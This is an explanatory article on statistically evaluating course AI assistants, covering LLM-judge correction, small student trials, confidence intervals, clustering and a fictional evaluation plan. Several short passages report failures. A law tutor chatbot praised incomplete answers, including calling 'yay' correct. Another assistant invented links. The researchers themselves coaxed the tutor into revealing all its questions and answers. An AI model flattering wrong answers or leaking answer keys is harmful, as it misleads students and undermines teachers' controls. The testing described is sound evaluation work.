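effective number = *n* / (1 − *ρ*² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of expert ratings, *N* is the number of answers the judge rated, and *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In our example *ρ*² is 0.30, so the 100 expert ratings are worth about 141, assuming a refined version of the method that gives a weak judge less weight. With 200,000 judged answers instead of 2,000, they would be worth 144. A better judge would help much more. With a *ρ*² of 0.6 and the original 2,000 answers, they would be worth 233. Arawjo recommends a *ρ*²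 of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge with a *ρ*² below 0.2.

### When the correction fails

The correction works only if the experts rate a random sample of the answers that the judge rated, and not, say, the answers that drew complaints. The method also assumes the experts are right, so if they are too strict or overlook invented citations, the corrected figure will have the same error.

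Staff also shouldn't tune the judge's prompt on the sample they use for the correction, because the judge would then fit those answers better than the rest and the correction would be too small. Arawjo counts even informal changes as tuning, such as rewording a sentence after looking at a few disagreements. It's safer to use one batch of expert ratings to tune the judge and another, with at least 30 ratings for each version of the assistant, for the correction.

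Each version needs its own ratings because a judge can be much better at assessing one model's answers than another's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by adding the share of right answers it passes to the share of wrong answers it fails and subtracting 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. On a set of biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 when judging Gemma 3's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models made the better one look worse.

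Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose a correction based on these two shares. In our example, the judge passes 75 of the 78 good answers (96 percent) and fails 11 of the 22 bad ones (50 percent). The corrected estimate is

(0.85 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.76

This method can use expert ratings from last semester, even if the share of good answers was different then, as long as the judge still recognizes good and bad answers as well as it did then. Fiedler's results show that this may not be true. The method also gives a wider interval here than the 100 expert ratings alone, from about 63 to 90 percent by the formula of Lee and colleagues.

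Uncorrected scores can also understate progress. If the assistant improved from 78 to 95 percent good answers, this judge's pass rate would rise only from 86 to 94 percent, because the judge already passes half of the bad answers.

High agreement with experts doesn't remove the need for a correction. In Arawjo's simulations of two equally good versions, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could produce a statistically significant difference 37 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. This can happen if the judge slightly favors longer answers and one version's answers are longer. On rating scales, the risk was greatest when weighted kappa was between 0.8 and 0.9, probably because a small, consistent bias looks like a reliable result when the judge makes few random errors.

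### Full coverage and fit

The case for judging every answer is stronger for finding bad answers than for estimating how many there are. In our example, the judge fails 300 of the 2,000 answers. If the sample is typical, about 236 of these are bad. A teacher could read all 300 in 25 hours, while 300 answers picked at random would contain only about 69 bad ones. The judge can also flag answers the same day, even in exam week, while a correction can still reach the student in time. But it would miss nearly half of the roughly 460 bad answers in the log.

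Skeptics worry about which bad answers a language model would miss. At EPFL, the model judge agreed with instructors less on relevance and completeness than on correctness, and it differed from them most when comparing an answer with the instructor's own. When the instructor deleted a live answer, the usual reason was poor fit, so a judge that checked only the mathematics would have passed many of the deleted answers.

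Part of this weakness comes from the human ratings, because the five instructors often disagree about relevance and no judge can agree with all of them. Barghorn and colleagues also used a simple prompt, and suggest that calibrating the judge on a small set of expert ratings might improve it. Staff can make the judge's task easier by turning a course rule into a narrow question, such as whether a reply to a hint request contains a complete function. Writing a question that detects when an explanation is too advanced for the student is much harder.

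Barghorn and colleagues propose that models check correctness while instructors concentrate on fit. This would save time, but their judge model gave full marks to about six of the 19 wrong answers. Instructors who read only for fit could easily miss those errors too, so some instructors still need to check the mathematics in a random sample of the answers the judge passed.

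## What a small trial with students can show

Correcting a judge takes around 100 expert ratings and a log with many more answers. When developers first let students try an assistant, they often have only a handful of volunteers and a few dozen answers. That is enough to find common faults, but not to measure how often they occur or to rule out rare ones.

In 2024, Antico, Giordano and colleagues built the Unimib Assistant, a custom version of ChatGPT that answers University of Milano-Bicocca students' questions about topics such as theses, scholarships and canteens. In September, six students used it freely while commenting aloud, and the team checked each answer against the documents it had uploaded. The team found that some answers were inaccurate and that the assistant sometimes overlooked information in its documents. When the assistant couldn't find a web page, it made up a link. The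 students also found the logo misleading and thought the Italian name unsuitable for international students. The team then added links and documents and changed the logo and the name.

A short calculation explains why so few students can find so much. If a fault affects a share *p* of queries, one query misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

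1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of queries with the fault | Seen in 10 queries | Seen in 30 queries | Seen in 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

A fault that affects 5 percent of queries has a 60 percent chance of not appearing in a trial of ten queries. Testers need 59 queries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and 299 for a fault that affects 1 percent.

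The formula assumes that someone recognizes the fault. In the statistics experiment by Li and colleagues, learners reported only about 15 percent of errors. If testers did no better, their chance of catching a fault that occurs 5 percent of the time would fall from 40 to 7 percent over ten queries. Antico and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the answers themselves.

A small trial can also reveal only the faults that its testers are able to trigger. Five of the six students were from psychology and one was from law, so an outdated rule in the chemistry department would probably never have come up. Antico and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some problems and plan a larger test with more departments and more international students.

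### Five rounds with a law tutor

Alimardani and Jane (2025), in *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All*, describe a series of slightly larger trials. Their chatbot, SmartTest, used GPT-4 to take students through exercises in a criminal law course at the University of Wollongong in Australia. They tested it in five weeks of tutorials in late 2023, with 26 to 43 students each time and sessions of at most ten minutes. They revised the prompt and the exercises between rounds.

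Students quickly exposed faults in SmartTest, which often praised incomplete answers. When it asked one student about a sentence reduction, the student typed "yay", apparently pleased by the praise for an earlier answer, and SmartTest called this absolutely correct. Other students used SmartTest to answer exercises their tutor had set, until the authors stopped this by adding an instruction to the prompt.

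Alimardani and Jane tested SmartTest extensively before each round, sometimes changing the format of the prompt more than 20 times, but they still missed a fault that appeared in the last round. One question had two correct answers, "rehabilitation" and "specific deterrence". If a student gave "rehabilitation" first and then just "deterrence", SmartTest accepted the incomplete second answer. It usually caught the same omission when students answered in a different order. They had tried many possible replies, but not "rehabilitation" followed by "deterrence".

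When staff can already imagine a rare fault, testing for it directly is more efficient than running more student sessions. To find out whether students could get around SmartTest's restrictions, Alimardani and Jane tried to do so themselves. After several attempts, they got SmartTest to list all its questions and the correct answers.

### How uncertain a small percentage is

Suppose 24 of the 30 answers in a trial are good. The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval is 80% ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), which gives 66 to 94 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on 80,000 simulated sets of 3 to 100 results with known true success rates. Even with 100 results, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula fails when every answer is good, because the interval then runs from 100 to 100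 percent.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The usual formula calculates the standard error as if the true rate were the observed 80 percent. The Wilson interval instead contains every true rate that could plausibly have produced 24 good answers out of 30. If the true rate were 62.7 percent, the standard error would be 8.8 points, and the observed 80 percent would be 1.96 standard errors too high. If it were 90.5 percent, the standard error would be 5.4 points, and 80 percent would be 1.96 standard errors too low. These two rates are the ends of the interval, so it runs from about 63 to 90 percent. For an observed share *g* and *z* = 1.96, the formula is

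(*g* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*g*(1 − *g*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

An assistant at the bottom of this range gives a bad answer more than one time in three, and one at the top does so one time in ten. Staff can't tell from thirty ratings which of these they have. With 96 good answers out of 120, the interval would be 72 to 86 percent, which is about half as wide but requires four times as many ratings.

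The next table adds Wilson intervals to the SmartTest results. An error is a conversation in which the chatbot gave wrong or confusing information or failed to correct a student properly.

| Round | Exercise | Conversations with an error | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Problem scenario | 17 of 39 | 44% | 29–59% |
| 2 | Problem scenario | 23 of 43 | 53% | 39–67% |
| 3 | Problem scenario | 15 of 38 | 39% | 26–55% |
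| 4 | Short answers | 7 of 26 | 27% | 14–46% |
| 5 | Short answers | 2 of 32 | 6% | 2–20% |

A small trial is often enough to reject a poor assistant. The interval for round 2 starts at 39 percent of conversations containing an error, which is far too many for a tutor that students use alone. Round 5 looks much better, but up to one conversation in five could still contain an error, and few staff would release an assistant with that error rate.

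The fall in errors after round 3 is too large to be due to chance. But the type of exercise had changed, the expected answers were shorter and the prompt had been refined, so the trial can't show how much each change helped.

### When nothing goes wrong

Alimardani and Jane point out that if two students had given their answers in a different order, round 5 would have had no errors at all. That would have been a less reassuring result than it sounds. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

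*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an event never occurs in 32 conversations, the upper 95 percent confidence limit for its rate is 8.9 percent. For 30 answers the limit is 9.5 percent, so even if none of the 30 is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be nearly one in ten. The limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*, the number of conversations or answers. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 percent of answers are harmful, staff would need 299 answers with no harmful ones among them.

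*ChatEd* (Wang, Ramos and Lawrence, 2024), from the University of British Columbia, tested a course chatbot built on GPT-3.5 with 20 real student questions about databases. The course instructor and teaching assistants rated the answers, which averaged 5 out of 5 for accuracy. With only 20 questions, the true rate of inaccurate answers could still be as high as 14 percent.

The group's later course assistant used a similar design but ran on GPT-4 in 2023. Teaching assistants judged 10.1 percent of its answers to live queries harmful or wrong. If ChatEd had the same error rate, it would still have answered all 20 test questions without an error about 12 percent of the time. The later questions and rating criteria were different, so we can't say that the first test missed anything. But ChatEd's perfect score on 20 questions was no reason to expect an error rate well below 10 percent.

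### Comparing two versions

The error rate of the later UBC assistant fell from 10.1 percent in 2023 to 6.2 percent in 2024, after the team had changed the model and the prompt. To test whether this could be chance, we need the counts behind the percentages. For 2023 these have to be out of 79 queries, not the reported 75, because 7 of 75 would be 9.3 percent and 8 would be 10.7 percent. With 79, all four published percentages fit:

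| Published for 2023 | Count that fits |
|---|---|
| Harmful or wrong, 10.1% | 8 of 79 |
| Invalid questions, 21.5% | 17 of 79 |
| Needed more material, 72.2% | 57 of 79 |
| Helpful, leaving out invalid questions, 53.2% | 33 of the remaining 62 |

For 2024, 28 of 451 answers were harmful or wrong. The Wilson intervals for the rate of such answers are 5 to 19 percent for 2023 and 4 to 9 percent for 2024. An interval for the difference, calculated from these two, runs from a 13-point fall to a 2-point rise. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in five. The assistant may well have improved, but these data are also compatible with no change. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of this size, the team would have needed about 760 queries in each year.

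The evidence that helpful answers became more common is somewhat stronger. Their share rose from 53.2 percent (33 of 62) to 66.9 percent (261 of 390), and chance alone would produce such a difference about 4 percent of the time. But this calculation treats every query as independent, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many students asked the 79 queries. If a few students asked most of them, the evidence is weaker than the 4 percent figure implies.

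### Thirty answers from six students

Because answers to the same student tend to be similar, thirty answers given to six students are worth less than thirty given to thirty students. The design effect measures this loss. If each student contributes *m* answers, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *r* is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar the ratings of answers to the same student are. It is 0 if these ratings are no more alike than ratings of answers to different students, and 1 if they are identical. We divide the number of answers by the design effect to find the equivalent number of independent answers. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intraclass correlations between 0 and 0.20. None of the studies in this section reports *r* for the quality of an assistant's answers, so the examples below assume 0.1.

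If each of six students rates five answers and the correlation between one student's ratings is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, so the 30 answers carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. If 24 of the 30 are good, the confidence interval widens from 63–90 percent to roughly 59–92 percent. This correction is rough, because Bowyer and colleagues found that standard adjustments for grouped data are also unreliable on small samples.

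The loss can be much larger when a few students ask most of the questions. Kweon and colleagues report how often each group of students used the KAIST assistant in autumn 2024:

| Queries per student | Students | Queries in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 6 | 1,154 |
| 18 to 99 | 53 | 1,872 |
| 5 to 17 | 69 | 604 |
| 1 to 4 | 107 | 239 |
| None | 237 | 0 |

Of the 472 students, 235 used the assistant. They sent 3,869 queries, an average of 16.5 each, but six students sent 30 percent of the total. With this average as *m* and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + (16.5 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.55, so the 3,869 queries would carry about as much information as 1,520 independent ones.

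But that assumes everyone used the assistant equally. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, using the average group size underestimates the sample needed when groups differ in size. The paper recommends a different method if the standard deviation of group size is more than 0.23 times the mean. At KAIST, the standard deviation was at least 1.9 times the mean.

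The average of 16.5 queries per student who used the assistant is misleading because heavy users sent so many of the queries. The student behind a randomly chosen query sent at least 76 on average. This figure is a minimum because it treats students in the same row of the table as having sent equal numbers of queries, when one student sent 375. With 76 as *m*, the design effect is 8.5, so the 3,869 queries provide no more information than about 455 independent ones.

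Staff lose much less information if they rate a random sample. In a sample of 200 of these queries, each query would have about four others from the same student on average. The design effect would be about 1.4, so the 200 ratings would give about as much information as 144 independent ones. To calculate the design effect for their own course, staff need to know which answers went to the same student, even if only by a coded number. SmartTest's 178 conversations were anonymous, and some students may have taken part in several rounds, so nobody can calculate the design effect for the five rounds together.

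### Who takes part, and when

A small trial can also easily miss the students who will use an assistant most. If KAIST staff had picked 30 of the 472 students at random, they would have had a 67 percent chance of missing all six of the heaviest users. Students who had never programmed before sent an average of 62 queries each, compared with 4.5 for advanced programmers, so a trial with volunteers from the computer science department would have tested the assistant mostly on people who hardly needed it.

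Volunteers may also judge an assistant more kindly than other students do. Caccavale, Gargalo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning*, studied a chatbot at the Technical University of Denmark built on a small open model, FLAN-T5 base. The chatbot played a pharmaceutical company in a mock audit, a role that teachers had played before. In spring 2024 and spring 2025, student groups could choose between the chatbot and a teacher. Asked why they had chosen the chatbot, ten of the 2025 volunteers mentioned curiosity. Three wanted to help develop it, which gave them a reason to rate it generously in a survey.

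In fall 2025, all six students in a smaller class audited both the teacher and an improved version of the chatbot. Their ratings of its answers were much lower:

| Students | Average rating of the chatbot's answers, 1 to 5 | Average rating of the teacher's answers, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024, groups chose one | 3.54 (13 students) | 3.79 (14 students) |
| Spring 2025, groups chose one | 3.67 (18 students) | 4.00 (13 students) |
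| Fall 2025, all used both | 2.33 (6 students) | 4.33 (the same 6) |

One explanation is that the earlier volunteers were curious and well disposed. Another is that the fall students, unlike the volunteers, could compare the chatbot directly with a teacher. Caccavale and colleagues also caution that the fall students had a different background. The study can't separate these explanations.

The trial also provides less evidence than six pairs of ratings suggest. The paper reports a p-value of 0.008 for the difference in answer quality, but the test treats the 12 ratings as coming from 12 people, when six students gave two each. If each student's preference were a coin toss, all six would agree 3 percent of the time. The students also worked in two groups of three, and each group shared one conversation with the chatbot. If the members of each group formed a common opinion, the two groups would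 agree by chance half of the time.

The students' comments are more reliable evidence of what to fix than the ratings. In the spring, users complained that the chatbot forgot the earlier conversation and misunderstood complex questions. One of the fall students also said it got confused when asked to elaborate. The repeated complaint is a good reason to improve how the chatbot handles follow-up questions, even though there are too few ratings to show how much better the teacher was.

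Students' curiosity about an assistant fades, so staff who run a single session may overestimate how willing students will be to use it in week ten. Timing also affects what students ask. For example, a test in September will contain few questions about resits. Staff can reduce both problems by repeating a small trial at several points in the semester, as Alimardani and Jane did, and by recruiting some students who have never used the assistant.

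### Testing outcomes instead of answers

Alimardani and Jane describe the view of some researchers that a chatbot should be judged by the net value it provides, mistakes included, rather than by its answers. On this view, staff should compare students who have the assistant with students who don't, and measure what they learn or whether they complete the right form on time. Checking only the answers would miss that a correct answer is useless to a student who misunderstands it, and that a flawed one may still get a student thinking.

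A large experiment at the University of Oxford supports this view. According to VentureBeat, the researchers gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical cases and asked them to work out what was wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever methods they normally would at home. When given the cases directly, the models identified relevant conditions 94.9 percent of the time. People using the models did so in at most 34.5 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent for the control group.

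People did worse with the models, although a test of the models alone would have led staff to expect a great benefit. Simulated patients played by a language model identified relevant conditions 60.7 percent of the time, so they didn't reveal the full problem either. We can't transfer these percentages to a course assistant, because the participants were acting out written cases and newer models may ask better questions. But a student can also leave out a crucial detail or ignore good advice, and rating the answer alone wouldn't show the effect.

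Comparing the grades of students who chose to use an assistant with the grades of those who didn't is not enough to show whether the assistant affected them. In the Danish course, chatbot users averaged 6.8 in 2024, while the whole class averaged 7.9 on a scale where 12 is the top grade. In 2025 the averages were 8.7 and 9.1. Caccavale and colleagues note that students aiming for a top grade may have preferred the teacher, so the chatbot may have had no effect on the grades.

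Random assignment solves this problem, but small trials can detect only large effects. In *Help or Hype?* (Tsang, 2025), 49 students in an embedded systems lab at the University of California, Davis, used chatbots to prepare for half of their assessments. Each student served as their own comparison, which makes a trial more precise. Students were generally positive about the chatbots, but using one did not predict their performance. With only 49 students, a small benefit or harm could easily have gone unnoticed.

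*Examining the Relationship Between Randomization Strategies and Contamination in Higher Education Interventions* (Mata, Meyer and Page, 2026) shows how large a trial may have to be. It describes a trial of a chatbot at Georgia State University that texts chemistry students reminders, encouragement and practice quizzes, and answers questions. In an earlier trial in online courses, a chatbot of this kind raised the share of students earning an A or B by about four percentage points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. The new trial, planned for eight lectures of about 200 students each, has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a benefit as large as the earlier one.

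By the same standard, a trial with 15 students in each group can detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more. On an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the assistant would have to raise the average by about 15 points for the trial to detect its effect. To detect an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, staff would need about 1,900 students in each group, or somewhat fewer if they adjusted for earlier grades.

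Students also talk to each other, which makes the treatment and control groups more alike. In the pilot, no student in the control group asked for access to the chatbot. But in a survey, 30 percent of the respondents who had the chatbot said they had shared its messages or information from them with classmates. If a share *c* of the control group effectively receives the treatment, the smallest detectable effect rises from 0.13 to 0.13 / (1 − *c*). It is 0.14 when *c* is 10 percent and 0.19 when *c* is 30 percent.

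One way to limit sharing between groups is to assign whole laboratory sections instead of individual students, which keeps students who work together in the same group. But students in a section resemble each other, which raises the smallest detectable effect to 0.25. Mata and colleagues therefore prefer to assign individuals and accept some sharing. The same reasoning probably applies to a course assistant, although students may find it easier to ask a friend's assistant a question than to pass on a series of text messages.

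Outcomes rarely show which answers failed, and this is the main objection to relying on them. If students with the assistant score two points lower on the exam, the cause could be wrong formulas, overly complete solutions or time spent on vague replies, and each needs a different fix. Alimardani and Jane note that several studies reporting better student performance with chatbots don't discuss how often the chatbots were wrong. An average gain can also hide serious harm to a few students, such as those who missed an exam because the assistant gave them the wrong date.

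The Oxford researchers could explain their result because they had kept the transcripts. One participant with the symptoms of gallstones described severe stomach pain after a takeaway but didn't say where it hurt, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. In other conversations, the model named a relevant condition but the participant didn't adopt it. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7 percent of its conversations, far more often than participants gave one in their final answers. Better answers, such as a question about where the pain was, might have helped the participant with gallstones, but those who had already received the right suggestion needed help recognizing it.

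## Combining the three sources over one semester

This section works through an evaluation plan for an invented assistant in a first-year statistics course, and all the results are fictional. The course has 300 students, who send about 3,000 queries over 14 weeks. The plan allows five minutes per rating, which is close to the EPFL instructor's pace. It also allows ten minutes to write each reference answer, but that figure is a guess.

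Before and during the semester, experts decide whether they would let each answer stand without a correction. If not, they note why. Using one standard throughout makes the test score comparable with the live ratings. Comparing the two was the main difficulty at EPFL.

### Before the semester

Staff draw 200 questions at random from last year's course forum and the teachers' inbox. They remove names but keep the vague questions and the ones that no course document answers, which make up a fifth of this set. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) also recommends including unanswerable questions and recording whether each question came from real use, a past failure or a model.

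A program splits the 200 questions at random into two halves. The prompt writer can use one half, the tuning set, as often as they like, with an automated judge doing most of the scoring. A colleague keeps the other half locked.

Shortly before the semester, the colleague sends the locked questions through the page that students will use, and teachers rate the answers. Staff have agreed to release the assistant if at least 84 of the 100 answers are good, because the confidence interval then starts just above 75 percent, the lowest rate they would accept. The assistant gives 86 good answers, 71 of them to the 80 answerable questions and 15 to the 20 that no document answers.

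Staff also list 15 facts that the assistant must get right, such as the exam date and whether students may bring a calculator. They ask about each fact in four wordings, and all 60 answers have to be correct. These answers don't count towards the 86, because staff chose the questions for their importance.

The teachers' own past answers would be too low a threshold for an assistant that answers students directly. An assistant that only matched the teachers in the Dodona data from Van Mullem and colleagues would fail about one question in three.

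### Why half of the questions stay locked

A new prompt can do much better on the questions used to develop it without doing better on others. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for smaller models. In one task, GPT-4.1 Mini decided whether statements in court were hearsay. Its score rose from 76 to 96 percent on the 25 questions used to choose the best prompt, but only from 35 to 36 right answers on 49 hidden questions, where the new prompt fixed seven answers and broke six.

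In a separate run, the assistant answered 44 of 64 test questions correctly with the initial prompt. With the rewritten prompt, it answered 47 correctly when GPT-5 had not seen these questions, and 61 when GPT-5 had seen them.

Luck also affects results when the tuning set is small. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 tuning questions right, but one later got ten more right than the other on 120 hidden questions. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a smaller gain on 500 new tasks than on the 24 used to select the prompt, and attributes the difference to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge rather than to memorization.

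The gap between scores on tuning questions and hidden ones isn't inevitable. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026), a study of hospital discharge notes, reports nearly the same agreement scores on 150 notes used for tuning and 150 hidden ones. A larger tuning set probably helps, but staff need hidden questions to check whether it has helped enough.

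Hidden questions also lose their value if staff keep using them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) points out that analysts can easily overfit to hidden data if they repeatedly adapt their work to the results on it. In our course, an assistant that answers 78 percent of questions well has about a 9 percent chance of reaching 84 out of 100 by luck. If staff revised the prompt and tried again after every failure, some version would probably pass eventually, so they use the locked set at most twice before drawing new questions.

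### During the semester

As queries arrive, a program picks one in fifteen at random, or about 200 over the semester, and experts rate the answers every week.

A second sample is for finding errors. The program flags an answer if the student pressed thumbs-down or repeated the question, if the search found nothing similar, or if the automated judge failed the answer. It flags 300 of the 3,000 answers. About 20 of these are already in the random sample, and experts rate another 80 drawn at random from the rest. Staff finalize each week's list of flagged answers before they draw from it. If a complaint arrives later, they read the answer but don't add it to the flagged group, because its chance of selection would then be unclear.

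Exam week brings 40 percent of the queries and therefore about 112 of the 280 ratings. Those ratings take more than nine hours, so staff need to find a rater for that week in advance.

Students see the question "Did this answer the question you meant to ask?" under one answer in five, including all 200 in the random sample. They can choose yes or no and add a comment. If 40 percent respond, about the rate in the weekly course surveys described earlier, staff get 240 replies, 80 of them about answers that an expert also rates. The experts rate each answer before they see the student's reply. A "no" doesn't count as a flag, since most answers don't have the question under them.

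The expert ratings also help staff interpret missing feedback. If experts accept 88 percent of the answers that students gave feedback on but only 70 percent of the rest, the students who responded had received better answers, so their approval overstates the assistant's quality.

Staff will want to improve the assistant before the semester ends, but frequent changes, like those at EPFL, leave few ratings for each version. In our plan, staff correct documents whenever necessary and log the date, but change the prompt or model only at the start of week 7.

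Even a change that looks harmless needs testing. Commey added generic rules to the prompts of two small open models. One of them, Qwen 2.5, met the requirements for citations and content on 26 of 30 questions about documents without the rules, but on 9 when the rules were appended to the user's message.

Most changes have smaller effects, and the locked set is too small to measure them. Commey suggests 400 to 600 questions per version to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. This is about right for pass rates near 90 percent, but rates near 70 percent require about 1,250. Staff can learn more from 100 questions by listing every answer that became better or worse, as Mitra and Mahmud recommend. In five of their nine comparisons, at least five times as many answers changed as the difference in total scores suggested.

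### How failures become test questions

*Enhancing Learning Assistant Quality Through Automated Feedback Analysis and Systematic Testing* (Alier-Forment, Pereira-Valera et al., 2025) describes a way to turn live exchanges into tests. Its open-source framework, LAMB (Learning Assistant Manager and Builder), lets teachers set up assistants in learning platforms such as Moodle. Users mark answers as good or bad and can explain why. Staff then edit selected exchanges into a test suite, where each prompt has an example of a correct or incorrect answer.

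After a change to the assistant's prompt, search or documents, LAMB sends the assistant all of these prompts again. A strong language model compares the new answers with the expected ones, scores them and explains its scores. Alier-Forment and colleagues describe how this process works and report measurable gains in reliability, but they give no figures.

Suppose a student in our course asks in week 3 whether the first quiz is open-book. The assistant says yes, because last year's syllabus is still in the collection. The student doesn't know this is wrong and so doesn't complain, but the answer is in the random sample and a rater notices the error. Staff remove the old syllabus and write to the student.

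They then save the question as a test case, with a note that a good answer must say the quiz is closed-book. If the question depended on earlier messages, they save those too. *FlexEval* (Christie, Moreau-Pernet and colleagues, 2024) describes a testing tool for educational chatbots that uses this approach. The tool reruns the beginnings of conversations that went wrong and evaluates how a new version of the chatbot continues them. A second teacher checks that the note is clear. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and calls 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures a good start.

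An expert has to confirm every failure before it enters the suite. A thumbs-down may come from a student who wanted the full solution, and a test case built on that complaint would reward the assistant for giving solutions away.

Staff should also run each failed question several times before they fix anything. Experts find 63 bad answers in our course. If a third of them came from questions the assistant gets right half the time, about ten would pass on a second try without any change, and staff might wrongly credit a new prompt for the improvement.

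A fix for one question can spoil the answer to another, so the suite also needs questions that the assistant already handles well. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a paper on a system for improving small models, adds 30 to 100 passing cases for every 100 failures. At that ratio, if staff turn 40 failures into test questions, they need 12 to 40 passing ones, which can include the 15 essential facts. Once the fixes work, staff should run the suite after every change as a regression test, to check that the assistant can still do what it could do before. Anthropic recommends a pass rate near 100 percent for such tests.

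The pass rate on this suite doesn't measure the assistant's overall quality. The assistant fails all 40 cases when they are first added, even though most students get good answers. After the fixes it may pass 38, even if live quality has barely changed, because students keep asking other questions on which nobody has yet seen it fail.

Adding the failures to the locked set would also distort its score, so staff keep them in a separate file. The program sets aside another 100 random queries for next year's locked set, and nobody reads them until then.

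### The estimate and what it costs

At the end of the semester, staff have these ratings:

| Group | Queries | Rated | Good | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 2,700 | 180 | 162 | 90% |
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 55 | 55% |

Weighting each group by its share of the queries gives

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 55% = 86.5%

The standard error is

√(0.9² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 180 + 0.1² × 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) = 0.021

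or 2.1 percentage points. A design effect of 1.4, because some students receive several of the rated answers, raises this to 2.5 points. The 95 percent interval is then about 82 to 91 percent. It describes the mix of versions that students used. If 60 percent of the ratings come from after the change in week 7, an estimate for the newer version alone has a margin of about 6 points instead of 5.

The 80 extra ratings of flagged answers only reduce the estimate's standard error before the adjustment from 2.4 points to 2.1. But they identify 36 bad answers, compared with 27 from the 200 random ratings.

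| Work | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Select and clean past questions | 200, two minutes each | 6.7 |
| Write reference answers | 200 | 33.3 |
| Calibrate two raters | 20 answers each and a one-hour meeting | 5.3 |
| Check the automated judge on tuning questions | 50 ratings | 4.2 |
| Rate the locked test | 100 answers, 30 of them twice | 10.8 |
| Check the essential facts | 60 answers, one minute each | 1.0 |
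| Rate the random sample | 200 answers | 16.7 |
| Rate extra flagged answers | 80 answers | 6.7 |
| Second ratings to measure agreement | 60 answers | 5.0 |
| Turn failures into test questions | 40, ten minutes each | 6.7 |
| Read students' comments | 15 minutes a week | 3.5 |
| Investigate a conflict, if there is one | 120 ratings | 10.0 |

The total is about 110 hours, and writing reference answers takes almost a third of it. Staff with less time could write a line or two on what each answer must contain instead of full answers, or use a smaller tuning set. Halving the random sample would save only eight hours and widen the final estimate's margin of error from about 5 to 7 points.

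### When the sources disagree

In our course the test and the live ratings agree, but often they won't. Averaging conflicting results would hide the reason for the conflict, so it is better to check that the gap is too large to be chance and then read the answers on which the sources differ. Experts decide whether an answer is true, students know what they meant to ask, and the person in charge of the course decides how much help an answer may give.

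Suppose the assistant scored 90 percent on the locked test, but experts accept only 65 percent of its live answers. Students may be asking harder questions than those in the test, the assistant may have changed, or the raters may have become stricter. Staff can find out by mixing 40 stored answers from the original test, 40 current answers to the same questions and 40 live answers, then having experts rate them without knowing which group each came from.

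| Original test answers | Today's answers to the same questions | Live answers | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The raters have become stricter |
| High | Low | Low | The assistant or its documents have changed |
| High | High | Low | Students' questions differ from the test questions |

With 40 answers in each batch, staff have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 65 percent. If the high score came from the tuning set, the prompt may fit those questions too closely, and the score on the locked set will show whether it does.

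High student approval can also coincide with low expert ratings, as it did at EPFL. Students may have missed errors or been glad to get a complete solution, or the experts may object to an answer length that suits students. Missed errors are plausible because 39 percent of the EPFL survey respondents trusted the model enough to use its answers without always checking them, and instructors described its errors as typically subtle.

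To separate these causes, a second expert reads the answers that students approved and the first expert rejected, without knowing either verdict, and writes down what is wrong with each. There may be only about ten such answers among 80 pairs. If the answer is false, the student's approval doesn't count and the student needs a correction. If it gives away too much, the course's rule on solutions applies. If the only objection is length or style, staff can check the student's next attempt at the exercise. If most of these students then solve it themselves, the experts' standard may be too strict.

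When students disapprove of answers that experts accept, staff should first compare the thumbs-down votes with the replies to the randomly placed question. If only the votes are negative, dissatisfied students are probably voting more often than others. If both are negative, an expert rereads the answer along with the student's comment and next message.

For example, a student asks "Can I use a t-test here?" and gets a correct list of the test's conditions. The expert accepts the answer, but the student replies "no" and explains that "here" meant the data in exercise 4. Both the assistant and the expert had misunderstood the question. Other comments may show that the answer was slow or hard to read, or that the student wanted the solution and got a hint. A slow answer needs a technical fix, but a hint that follows the course's rule can stay. Staff keep the expert's first verdict for the estimate,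 because most answers have no comment that could change it.

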